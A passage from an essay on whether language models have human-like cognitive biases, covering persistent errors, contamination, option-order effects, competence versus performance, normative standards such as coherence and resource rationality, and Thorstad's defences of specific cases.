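In most of the models, nearly all of the persistent error was spread. The leans were small and went in different directions. The difference in direction was clearest on items where X combined several claims and was true only if all of them were, as in the Linda problem. DeepSeek and Haiku tended to give the combination a higher probability than their other answers implied, which fits the human tendency to overrate conjunctions. Gemini tended to give it a lower probability than its other answers implied, by an average of 0.32 log-odds when the prompt described the sources' reliability in words instead of numbers.

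These estimates come from 83 comparisons drawn from 57 items. By a rough calculation from the published spread and noise, the leans of DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku are only about two standard errors from zero. The evidence that some models have persistent errors is therefore stronger than the evidence about which way they lean.

### Is an error without a direction a bias?

Gemini's persistent errors are systematic in the sense that they recur when it is asked the same question again. But most of them cancel out across many different items, so they do not count as biases in the heuristics-and-biases programme, where a bias is an error in a consistent direction.

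An error can change direction from case to case and still be a bias, provided that some feature of the case predicts the direction. In Tversky and Kahneman's analogy with vision, people overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them on very clear days. Over a whole year these errors might average to zero, but they are not noise, because the weather predicts the direction of each one.

Nobody has yet identified such a feature for the errors that Potash found. One may exist, but each error could instead depend on something as particular as the invented names in the item, since the names and records stayed the same across all three wordings of the question. Testing the same numbers with new names would help to decide. Until then, these errors are better described as stable quirks than as biases.

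Potash suggests that, because the errors have no common direction, they come from each model's own training rather than a shared heuristic. The variation in direction alone does not support this, because a single heuristic can cause opposite errors on different items. For example, judging distance by blur makes objects seem too far away in haze and too close in clear air. It is better evidence that Gemini and DeepSeek leaned in opposite directions on the same type of item, since a shared heuristic should have pushed both the same way.

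Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "bias" in the statistical sense, which does include such quirks. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Both terms refer to repeated answers from one model. The fraction of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence.

If a question has four options and A is correct, a model that always picks B has an error of 2, all of it bias. This figure uses squared differences, one of the error measures they tried. A model that picks A in 40 percent of runs and each of the other options in 20 percent has an average error of 1.2. Variance accounts for 0.72 of that, so the model's error-incoherence is 0.6. The remaining 0.48 counts as bias even though the model picks each wrong answer equally often.

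Squaring the bias on each question before summing prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling. If a model gave the same wrong boiling point in every run, the error would also count as bias under this measure, though psychologists would not call it a cognitive bias.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Such questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors varied more. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. The share of the error due to variance fell with size on easy questions, but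 stayed level or rose on the hardest ones.

Making the models larger therefore did not make their remaining errors on hard questions more consistent. Averaging E answers to the same question, however, reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged. A single answer to a hard question is thus weak evidence of a bias, especially if the model reasons at length.

### Test items that models have seen before

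Repeating a question removes noise but doesn't fix a flaw in the question. The best-known flaw is that the question, and often its solution, was in the training text. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, adds that a model need not have seen the exact question, because it may be able to piece together an answer from similar ones, a process the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval.

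Mitchell recommends control experiments and gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been reading facial expressions to know when to stop.

A memorised solution can hide a bias or produce an apparent one. A model that has learned the solution to the Linda problem may pass it and still commit the conjunction fallacy elsewhere. Models wrongly answered "switch" to Avena and colleagues' altered version of the Monty Hall problem because they had memorised the solution to the original.

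In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) generated new conjunction problems to get around this, then tested how much the models still depended on the famous Linda problem. They gave models 500 of the new problems, each preceded by a worked example. The example was the Linda problem in one condition and the same problem about someone called Bob in the other. If the name made no difference, the number of problems a model solved only after the Linda example should have been close to the number it solved only after the Bob example.

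For GPT-4 Turbo the numbers were 110 and 13, and for Mistral Large they were 286 and 18. GPT-4o showed no detectable effect at first, with 14 and 18. When Jiang and colleagues used an example with step-by-step reasoning, its numbers rose to 64 and 22. They call this effect token bias, meaning that changing some tokens leaves the logic intact but shifts the answers in a predictable direction. These models are now old, but the early 2026 models that Avena and colleagues tested also did worse on disguised versions of famous paradoxes.

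In another experiment, which needs a different interpretation, Jiang and colleagues took 400 conjunction problems in which the added detail fitted the story and replaced that detail with an unrelated one. In their illustration, a law enforcement worker who cares about his cultural heritage learns the ukulele instead of joining cultural preservation organisations. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o solved 360 problems only when the detail was unrelated and 5 only when it fitted.

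Jiang and colleagues count this, too, as evidence that the models were not really reasoning, since the conjunction rule holds whatever the detail is. But the representativeness heuristic also predicts it, since a person who judges by resemblance should make the error when the detail fits and avoid it when it doesn't. The Linda and Bob result looks like an effect of familiarity with one text, whereas this error appears under the same conditions as a human bias. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o made almost no errors on either version.

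### The order of the options

Many bias tests are multiple choice, and models tend to favour some positions in a list over others. If the "biased" answer always comes first, a preference for the first option will look like the bias under study.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured in 2023 that the order of the options affects a model's answer when the model is uncertain between its top two or three choices. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites later results that fit this conjecture. Tamba tested four models on every order of the options and could detect an effect only where accuracy was roughly 60 to 95 percent. Above that range, the models got nearly everything right regardless of the correct option's position.

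Current models still have a weaker form of the preference. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) shuffled five options before each run. Across 29,580 answers in one set of scenarios, Claude chose the first option 22.1 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected if position had no effect. On video questions, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) detected no preference for the first option in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still chose the last one too rarely.

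A small average effect can hide larger effects on individual items. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the three options of each question. An average from one fixed order was off by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8 percent of the items the model switched between a definite answer and "unknown" when only the order changed.

Shuffling the options keeps a model's preference for certain positions from distorting the average for some other bias, but it doesn't make the preference itself an artefact. A model that chooses differently when the same options are reordered violates invariance, and if it consistently favours the first position, the error is systematic. People filling in written surveys also tend to favour options near the top of a list. Whether this preference counts as a nuisance or as the finding depends on which bias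 the experiment was meant to measure.

### Changes that move models but not people

If harmless changes to a question shift a model's answers in similar ways to a biasing change, the shift after the biasing change is poor evidence of that bias. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this with survey questions. They made five kinds of change known to affect people's answers, such as replacing "not allow" with "forbid" or reversing the order of the options. They also made three kinds of change, all misspellings or scrambled letters, that earlier research had found not to affect people. They put 2,578 pairs of questions to nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families and collected 50 answers to each question.

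None of the nine models followed the human pattern on all five biases, and misspellings significantly changed every model's answers. The base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters came closest to the human pattern, but misspellings still affected its answers in the tests for three of the biases. People who are sure of their opinions are less easily swayed by wording, but in seven of the nine models the size of the shift had no relation to how consistently the model had answered the original question.

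Training on human feedback made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to most of the biasing changes but more sensitive to the misspellings. So a lower bias score after such training doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become steadier in general.

Tjuatja and colleagues took the human pattern from earlier research and did not put their own questions to people, so they could compare the direction of the shifts but not their size. The models they tested are also several generations old, though their method has held up better than their results. Potash's rewordings similarly show how much current models' answers move when nothing relevant has changed.

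### Like-for-like comparison

Scrambled letters may be a bigger change for a model than for a person. A misspelt word usually breaks into different tokens from the correct one, while a human reader often recognises it at a glance.

Psychologists face this problem with infants and animals, and deal with it by distinguishing competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported things to fall, and may drop their toys only because they control their hands poorly.

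Firestone recommends giving people and machines the same constraints where possible. Image classifiers that had to choose from a fixed list of labels gave seemingly bizarre answers, confidently labelling certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Researchers can also give machines human constraints. They altered images to fool networks that processed them through a simulated retina, and the altered images also fooled people who saw them briefly. A fair test sometimes needs different materials for people and machines, much as experimenters reward rats with water and adults with money.

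Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids any claim that a model "knows" things. They use the term "auxiliary factor" for something that hides a competence. The task may demand an extra skill, the model may be unable to do enough computation before it must answer, or another process in the network may interfere with the right one.

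In one of their cases, an early comparison found that people handled the grammar of sentences with several nested clauses better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Comparisons between machines and people also need an accurate measure of human performance. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against "anthropofabulation", which is scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. A model that commits the conjunction fallacy half the time does badly by the standard of probability theory, but better than Tversky and Kahneman's undergraduates, 85 percent of whom committed it.

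### When does the excuse make bias untestable?

Evidence of competence can show that a model is able to reason about probability, but it does not by itself show that the model is unbiased. Bias is a matter of performance, meaning how the model uses the abilities it has. The participants in the engineer experiment were biased in this sense, because they could use the proportions but ignored them once they had read a sketch.

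The distinction can still undermine a particular charge of bias if the error could have another cause, such as a misread question or too little computation. But someone can always suggest another cause. If "ideal conditions" just means whatever conditions lead to the right answer, no failure could ever count against a model.

An excuse for a model's failure is worth considering if it predicts something besides that failure. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models letter puzzles with the alphabet in a new order. People did about as well as on the ordinary puzzles, but the models did much worse. Defenders of the models replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as code execution. This can be tested, because if they are right, models with the tool should succeed. Similarly, if too little computation causes anchoring,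 the effect should fade as models reason for longer. Kraishan found no reliable fading, at least over the modest lengths he tried.

The help must not supply the answer, though. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues added a hint that explained the conjunction fallacy and told the model to choose the option with a single event. Success after that hint shows that a model can follow an instruction, but it is little evidence that the model could have applied the rule unprompted.

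Some errors are hard to attribute to the test. Firestone describes image networks that learned many visual relations but could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and nothing about the images obviously favoured people. Firestone concludes that the difference was probably real.

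Millière and Rathkopf offer a more principled test. A cause of failure is auxiliary if it lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. By this test, the heuristic of judging distance by blur is not auxiliary, because it explains both the usual successes and the errors in fog. The answer depends, though, on which competence is being tested. Judging by resemblance is auxiliary if the competence is applying Bayes' rule, but perhaps not if it is judging people from short descriptions, since resemblance may be what usually makes those judgements work. Researchers who choose the competence only after seeing the results can excuse or condemn almost any error.

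One of Potash's items provides a clearer case. It gave records for 300 batteries and asked how likely a random battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. Technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from an older production line, which responded better to it, so the success rate among slowly charged batteries was misleadingly high. In separate calls, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave every part of the correct calculation, and those parts imply 60.5 percent. Asked directly, it answered 67.35 percent, the misleading rate. GLM 5.3 made a similar error about fast charging. The models had the competence to answer correctly, and the misleading rate predicts the direction of their errors, but each model erred in only one of ten such comparisons, which is too few to call it a bias.

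## By what standard does a machine's answer count as an error?

The battery question had one right answer, because the prompt contained every number needed to work it out. In many bias tests, the researcher has to decide what an unbiased answer would be, and can get this wrong. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) described Steve, a shy, withdrawn but helpful man, to three chatbots and asked how likely he was to have each of five jobs. All three answered that he was most likely a librarian. Talboy and Fuller counted this as a bias because they considered the five jobs equally likely.

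An equal split would make sense for someone who knew nothing about Steve or the labour market. But some jobs employ far more people than others, and a shy manner is at least weak evidence about a person's work. Bayes' rule combines the two, and would give 20 percent for each job only by coincidence. Tversky and Kahneman, who invented Steve, objected instead that people ignored how many more farmers there are than librarians. The chatbots may have made that mistake too, but comparing their answers with an equal split is the wrong way to detect it.

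### Coherence and the sure loss

The usual argument for coherence is about betting. If an agent gives an event a 10 percent probability, it should accept $10 as a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 20 percent chance that she is a feminist bank teller. A bookmaker buys a "bank teller" ticket from the agent for $10 and sells the agent a "feminist bank teller" ticket for $20.

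The agent is now $10 down. If Linda is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays. If she is a feminist bank teller, both pay and the payments cancel out. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the agent owes the bookmaker $100. So it loses either $10 or $110, whichever is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is a Dutch book. An agent is open to one if and only if its probabilities are incoherent.

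A language model has no money to lose, and its answers in two separate conversations are not bets made by one gambler. But an insurer who used those answers to price policies would be bound by both, and a shrewd customer could exploit any inconsistency between them.

Another argument for coherence uses a scoring rule instead of a bookmaker. The penalty for each probability p is (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The table compares the total penalty for the two judgements about Linda with the total for an agent that gives 15 percent to both.

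| The truth about Linda | Penalty for 10% and 20% | Penalty for 15% and 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feminist bank teller | 1.450 | 1.445 |
| Bank teller, not a feminist | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| Not a bank teller | 0.050 | 0.045 |

The coherent pair does better in every row. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, under this scoring rule, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. So an agent that aims to be accurate has a reason to be coherent even if it never bets.

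### Accuracy and success in the world

Coherence does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose that A happens in 30 percent of cases, and A and B together in 29 percent. A model that answers 29 percent for A and 30 percent for both violates the conjunction rule, but each answer is off by only one point. A model that answers 90 percent and 10 percent satisfies the rule, but its answers are off by 60 and 19 points. The first model could improve a little by becoming coherent, but checking every judgement against every other takes computation that might be more useful elsewhere.

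The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that the heuristics-and-biases programme put too much weight on formal rules. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he objected to "unnecessarily narrow norms of sound reasoning". He later called such norms content-blind, because researchers apply them without first analysing the problem (Gigerenzer, 2001). For example, someone who judges how likely Steve is to be a librarian must first place him in a larger group, such as all shy men, all the men in his town, or all the men whom psychologists describe in experiments. The proportion of librarians differs from group to group, and the question does not specify which group is meant.

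Kahneman and Tversky took Gigerenzer to deny that any norm applies to a single case like Steve's. The philosophical paper *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* attributes to him the milder claim that norms for single cases may well exist, but researchers had assumed they knew which one applied. That complaint fits the chatbot test well.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that people also make large, systematic errors when they judge frequencies, where Gigerenzer's worry about single cases does not arise. In their experiment with lists of famous names, for example, anyone can check the answer by counting.

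Gigerenzer judges a way of deciding by how well it works in the environment where the agent uses it. Take-the-best, one of the heuristics he studied, compares two options on the most reliable cue and goes to the next cue only if they tie. For example, one might guess which of two cities is larger by checking only whether each has a team in the top football league. Take-the-best ignores most of the available information, yet it can predict better than statistical methods that use all of it, particularly when data are scarce. A method that weighs many cues has to estimate the weights, and with a small sample those estimates will partly fit noise. Take-the-best adds some statistical bias but reduces variance by more.

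Kahneman pointed out, in a note quoted in Collins's *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*, that much of the evidence for such heuristics comes from simulations. A simulation can show that a heuristic would succeed in a given environment, which is what matters for the norm. Whether people or machines use the heuristic is a separate question.

### The best use of limited resources

Success also depends on how much computation an agent can do. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe four goals for artificial agents, as distinguished by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility with every action. A calculatively rational agent would eventually find the best action, but perhaps too late, like a chess program that finds the winning move after its clock has run out. A boundedly rational agent, in the economist Herbert Simon's sense, takes the first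 option that is good enough. A boundedly optimal agent does at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources.

Russell and Devika Subramanian defined bounded optimality as a property of programs. In simplified notation, the best program for a machine M in an environment E is

l* = the program l, among those that M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility of running l on M in E. A bounded-optimal program may still give bad answers to some questions, if any change that fixed those answers would cost more elsewhere. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a program falls short of this standard. A better program that runs on the same machine would prove it.

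Resource rationality applies the same idea to minds. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths define the best heuristic, in simplified form, as

h* = the heuristic h, among those the mind can carry out, with the highest E[u(h)] − E[cost(h)]

where u(h) is the value of the result and cost(h) is the price of the time and mental effort spent reaching it.

Suppose someone has to estimate when George Washington became president of the United States. She starts from 1776, the year of independence, which is 13 years too early. Each step of further thought halves the remaining error but adds as much to her total loss as one year of error. With no adjustment her total loss is 13. After one step it is 6.5 + 1 = 7.5, after two steps 5.25, after three about 4.6 and after four about 4.8. She should stop after three steps, with an estimate about 1.6 years too early. If each step added twice as much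 to her loss, she should stop after two, 3.25 years too early.

Her estimate is biased towards the anchor in both cases. This is an error by the standard of accuracy, but it is the best she could do by the standard of resource rationality. People typically estimate a year around 1786.5, before the correct 1789.

The formula needs a cost of computation, and for a language model it isn't obvious whose cost to use. More reasoning takes more tokens, which the developer or the user pays for. A user planning surgery would accept an extra minute of computation much more readily than a user who wants a quick guess, so the same hasty answer might be an error for the first and reasonable for the second.

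### The training objective as a standard

A machine's answers could also be judged by the quantity its developers trained it to minimise or maximise. For a pretrained network, that is how well it predicts text. Suppose that in the training text 85 percent of the people who answer the Linda question choose the feminist bank teller, and the rest choose the bank teller. A network that gives those answers probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 has an average penalty, by the −log p formula, of about 0.42. If the network instead followed the conjunction rule and gave the fallacious answer a probability of only 0.05, its average penalty would be about 2.55. By this standard, it would be a mistake for the network to follow the conjunction rule when predicting people's answers.

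This helps to explain why a model might commit the fallacy, but it is a poor reason for calling the answer correct. Natural selection shaped the human brain through its effects on survival and reproduction, but nobody would defend the students' answer about Linda on the grounds that it helped them survive or reproduce. Later stages of training also have different objectives, so there may be no single objective by which to judge the finished model.

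Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that if people are going to rely on artificial agents for decisions, developers should first define what the output must achieve and then make the training objective match. On this view, a gap between the objective and the users' needs is a design fault and does not excuse the agent's answer.

### Does any norm bind a machine?

Kelly (2022) argues in *Bias* that a bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Kelly distinguishes a critical sense of the word from an innocuous one. A referee who favours the home team is biased in the critical sense, because impartiality is a genuine norm that referees ought to follow. A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time is biased in the innocuous sense, because it departs only from the standard set by a fair coin,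 which is not a norm it ought to follow.

A language model can easily be biased in the innocuous sense, since its answers need only depart systematically from the conjunction rule, as a biased coin's results depart from fifty-fifty. It is biased in the critical sense only if the rule is also a norm for the model. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the innocuous sense. If he is right, a charge of bias always requires a genuine norm, and researchers who call a model biased cannot defend the charge by comparing the model to a coin.

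Many philosophers doubt that norms bind language models, because the models may lack consciousness, unified agency, voluntary control or an understanding of norms. David Thorstad's *Cognitive bias in large language models* avoids this problem with a surrogate account, on which a model has a cognitive bias when its behaviour would be a cognitive bias in a human, whether or not any norm binds the model. In his example, a person who hears 19 famous women's names and 20 less famous men's names and then recalls more women than men shows availability bias. A model that makes the same judgement about the same list "under similar conditions" has the bias too.

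Thorstad acknowledges a weak point in the account, which is that the norms that bind models might be radically different from those that bind people. Judging a model as if it were a human would then apply the wrong standard. Thorstad replies that anyone who believes this should also think that looking for human biases in models is a poor way to study them. That is a fair reply to the researchers who accuse models of bias, since they borrowed the human tests, but it doesn't show that the two sets of norms are the same.

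The surrogate account can run into trouble even if resource rationality is the norm for both humans and models, because the same norm can give them different verdicts. The people in the experiment heard the names once and had to rely on memory, whereas a model usually has the whole list in its prompt and can reread it. A person who could reread the list and still got the count wrong would have much less of an excuse. Anyone using the surrogate account has to specify whether the imagined human must rely on memory or can reread the text, and that choice can decide whether the model's answer counts as a bias.

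### The card task

Thorstad's main argument is that many alleged biases in language models turn out not to be biases once we apply the defences that philosophers and psychologists already use for people. He applies this argument to three cases, beginning with a reasoning task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason.

Four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and each has another value on the other side. Which cards should you turn over to test the rule that if a card has an ace on one side, it has a two on the other? Only an ace paired with something other than a two breaks the rule, so by logic you should turn over the ace and the seven. Far fewer than 10 percent of people do. The rest tend to choose the ace and the two.

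The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that this is a sensible choice for someone who treats the task as one about probability. In their simplest model, you want to know which of two hypotheses is true: either an ace always has a two on its back, or the two values are unrelated. You should turn the cards that are expected to reduce your uncertainty most. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy,

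H = −Σ P(M) log₂ P(M)

where the sum runs over the two hypotheses M. If they are equally likely at first, H is 1 bit.

The result depends on how common aces and twos are. Suppose the chance of an ace is 10 percent and of a two 20 percent. If you turn the ace, you will find a two 100 percent of the time under the "always" hypothesis and 20 percent of the time under the "unrelated" hypothesis, or 60 percent of the time overall. Finding a two raises the probability of "always" to 0.83 and leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Finding anything else rules out "always" and leaves no uncertainty. The expected uncertainty is therefore 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so turning the ace removes an average of 0.61 bits from the initial 1 bit. The same calculation gives 0.15 bits for the two, 0.05 for the seven and 0.01 for the king. The most informative pair is the ace and the two, which people tend to pick.

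In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave several versions of the task to Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. It made the logical choice at most about half the time, and at most 20 percent of the time in many conditions. It showed a marked tendency to turn the card that corresponds to the two. Thorstad argues that anyone who accepts Oaksford and Chater's defence of people should accept it for Chinchilla as well. Critics have doubted that people can carry out the calculations this defence assumes, but that objection has less force against a large neural network. Chinchilla also moved substantially towards the logical answers after some practice on them, and Thorstad takes this as a sign that it had previously treated the task as one about probability.

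The practice result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that had been getting a logic problem wrong would also improve with practice. And the rule names the ace and the two, so a model that picked whichever cards the rule named would make the same choice without weighing any probabilities.

Oaksford and Chater's model makes a prediction that could separate these explanations. If 70 percent of cards were aces and 80 percent were twos, the seven would be worth 0.49 bits and the two only 0.03. An agent that chooses cards to reduce its uncertainty should change its choice when the prompt gives those frequencies, but an agent that copies from the rule should not. The case for the model in people rests partly on experiments that varied the probabilities, which are a different kind of support from a loose resemblance in Chinchilla's choices.

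Researchers also disagree about what the task requires. Wason told his participants to choose the cards they would have to turn over to find out whether the experimenter was lying about the rule. If the rule concerns only the four cards on the table, the frequency of aces elsewhere is irrelevant and the logical answer is right. The probabilistic defence works best if the cards represent a larger world that the participant is trying to learn about. Kelly's book discusses how charges of bias depend on the views of the person who makes them. This dispute is a clear example, since a psychologist who takes logic as the norm sees an error in the same choice that Oaksford and Chater see as efficient.

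### An "availability bias" below the base rate

The problem with the norm is easier to see in Thorstad's second case. Lin and Ng (2023), in *Mind the Biases*, trained BERT, an early and fairly small language model, to classify how two drugs interact based on a sentence about them. (Thorstad describes the model as GPT-3, which Lin and Ng used only to write paraphrases.) The categories were four types of interaction and "no interaction", which accounted for 85.2 percent of the examples.

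Lin and Ng then took 100 sentences, 20 from each category, and replaced the medical terms with "N/A". One of the results began with a drug that "competes with a N/A of N/A". They reasoned that a model given a sentence without content can only guess, so an unbiased model would choose each of the five categories 20 percent of the time. Their bias score for a category is the distance from that figure:

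score = |share of answers in the category − 20%|

After the model was trained on the full set of 25,296 examples, its score for "no interaction" was 52 points, which means it had put 72 percent of the sentences in that category. Lin and Ng called this a bias resembling availability because the model favoured the answer it had seen most often.

Thorstad objects that the model had good reason to favour "no interaction". Someone who knows that 85.2 percent of past cases showed no interaction, but nothing about the present case, should think that no interaction is 85.2 percent likely. By that standard 72 percent is, if anything, too low. The 20 percent figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If Lin and Ng had merged the four types of interaction into one, the "unbiased" share for no interaction would have risen from 20 to 50 percent.

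This rules out the 20 percent norm, but 72 and 85.2 percent are not directly comparable, because Lin and Ng counted the model's top answer for each sentence, not the probability it gave. A model that gave "no interaction" a probability of 85.2 percent for every sentence would choose it 100 percent of the time. The sentences also still contained some clues. Eighty of the 100 came from descriptions of real interactions, and words such as "competes" remained. The model may have chosen "no interaction" less often because of those clues, so the result doesn't show that it gave too little weight to the base rate.

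The results for smaller training sets show that the bias score has little to do with whether a model is wrong. The last column gives the F1 score for the four interaction types on real test sentences. F1 combines the share of interactions a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

| Training examples | Bias score for "no interaction" | Implied share of answers | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
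| 10 | 26.3 | 46.3% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 77.7 | 97.7% | 12.4% |
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 59.7% | 56.2% |
| 10,000 | 47.0 | 67.0% | 74.6% |
| 25,296 | 52.0 | 72.0% | 80.4% |

The model trained on ten examples had the lowest bias score, but it could hardly do the task. From 1,000 examples upwards, the bias score and the F1 score rose together.

One of Lin and Ng's results is harder to explain by base rates. They also trained a model on 2,000 examples from each category, so no category was more common than the others. For three of the four types of interaction, when this model misclassified a real interaction, it still chose "no interaction" more often than any other wrong category. Lin and Ng suggest this is because sentences without an interaction are more varied. The model may have learned something sensible, or it may have a real bias, but we cannot use the 85.2 percent to decide which.

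### Anchoring on someone else's code

Thorstad's third case comes from *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022). Jones and Steinhardt tested two code-writing models, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen, on a standard set of 164 programming problems. Before each problem they put an "anchor", a function that began with the first lines of a correct solution and then went wrong. In one version the wrong lines looped through the function's inputs and printed each one. The models then had to solve the problem, usually starting from the same correct lines.

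The anchors made both models less accurate. When the prompt included at least one line of the correct solution, Codex used the loop from the anchor in 32 to 61 percent of its programs. Another kind of anchor joined the inputs and returned the result. Codex reproduced the faulty last line of this anchor in 26 to 46 percent of its programs but copied the whole anchor in only 7 to 12 percent. Jones and Steinhardt concluded that the models adjust their output towards related solutions in the prompt, much as people's estimates stay close to an anchor.

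Thorstad points out that an anchoring bias is the misuse of an anchor. A house's listing price reasonably affects what people will pay for it, because the price carries information about the house. The anchors in Jones and Steinhardt's experiment were also informative because they contained part of the correct solution, unlike the random 87 percent in Malberg and colleagues' budget question. The models had also learned from prompts that people mostly wrote in good faith, so they should expect the code in a prompt to be relevant. Showing a bias would require evidence that the models relied on the anchors more than was warranted, which Jones and Steinhardt did not try to provide.

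Another experiment in the same paper, which Thorstad does not discuss, is a harder test of this defence. Jones and Steinhardt put an unrelated function before each problem, whose body was a single useless line, such as an instruction to print "Hello world!" or to stop with a "not implemented" error. Codex solved 32.9 percent of the problems without this addition and between 2.4 and 10.6 percent with it, depending on the line. On average, it wrote the useless line into 81 percent of its answers.

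The unrelated function does not help to solve the problem, so it is hard to say that Codex used information well. But a programmer who has left one function in a file unfinished may well have left the next one unfinished too, and a network trained to continue files should predict that. The useless line may therefore be a reasonable prediction of what the file contains, even though it is plainly wrong as an answer to someone who wants a working program.

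### The charge of excusing everything

Defences like these have annoyed psychologists for decades. Kahneman complained in 1981 that such critics recognise only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West called the attitude Panglossian, after Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who insists that everything is for the best. A determined defender with enough norms to choose from can nearly always find one that an answer satisfies.

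Thorstad denies being a Panglossian and says that his three cases do not clear models of other alleged biases. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2024) accepted one of these, saying that there is good evidence of framing effects in language models and that these effects are undesirable. In the later version, he lists framing among the alleged biases left for future work.

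The evidence he had accepted came from Talboy and Fuller, who gave the disease problem to ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023, and again in August, when they added GPT-4. The models chose a different programme when the question mentioned deaths instead of lives saved, except for Bard in August, which gave the same answer to both versions. This is weak evidence for a general conclusion, since a model's answer can change from one run to the next. But the standard for calling the switch an error is much more secure than in the drug study, because the numbers in the two versions are equivalent and no fact about diseases would justify choosing differently.

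Some errors are even harder to excuse because they fail by the standards of coherence, success and the best use of resources. In Knipper and colleagues' question about the two surgeons, choosing the one with the 83 percent success rate means a 17 percent risk of death instead of 11 percent. If those figures are all one knows, the choice is inconsistent with wanting to survive, it leads to more deaths, and avoiding it takes one subtraction. A model might still reproduce the choice because people often make it, but a patient would have no reason to excuse it on those grounds.

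Thorstad also argues for leniency on the grounds that very different agents are unlikely to share a mistake, but this argument is weak if one of them learned from the other's writing. His cases do show that an accusation of bias has to be argued one norm at a time. He examined only three of the reported biases, though, which is too few to tell what proportion would hold up under similar scrutiny.

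### What would decide between the norms

Thorstad recommends judging models in the settings where people propose to use them, and on several measures, including accuracy and speed. This can turn a dispute about norms into something researchers can measure.

In the case of Codex, they would need to know how often the code that comes before a problem is misleading in real projects. Suppose that following the surrounding code raises accuracy by 5 percentage points in ordinary files and lowers it by 25 in files with misleading code, which is within the range that Jones and Steinhardt found with their useless lines. If r is the share of misleading files, the habit helps overall when

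5 × (1 − r) > 25 × r

or when r is less than one in six. Below that level, Jones and Steinhardt's result would be the price of a useful habit. Above it, the habit would be a costly error. The 5 points are invented, but anyone with a collection of real files could measure both figures.

Even if the habit helps overall, another model of the same size might follow good code and ignore bad code. If such a model existed, the first would fall short of bounded optimality, because it could have done better with the same computing power.

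The harm done by each kind of mistake matters as well as its frequency. A hospital might use a model like Lin and Ng's to flag drug pairs for a pharmacist to check. If missing an interaction is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a pair is worthwhile whenever the probability of an interaction is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. With no information except the base rate, the probability is 14.8 percent, so the model should flag every pair. The hospital would therefore not want "no interaction" as the answer to any of Lin and Ng's empty sentences, whereas Lin and Ng wanted it for 20 percent of them, and a model built only to be right as often as possible would give it for all of them.

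The disease problem has no such loss to measure, because expected utility theory permits either programme. The harm is that if a health ministry takes advice from a model whose choice changes with the wording, whoever writes the prompt can choose the programme by deciding whether to mention the people who live or the people who die.

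## Is a bias copied from human text the machine's own?

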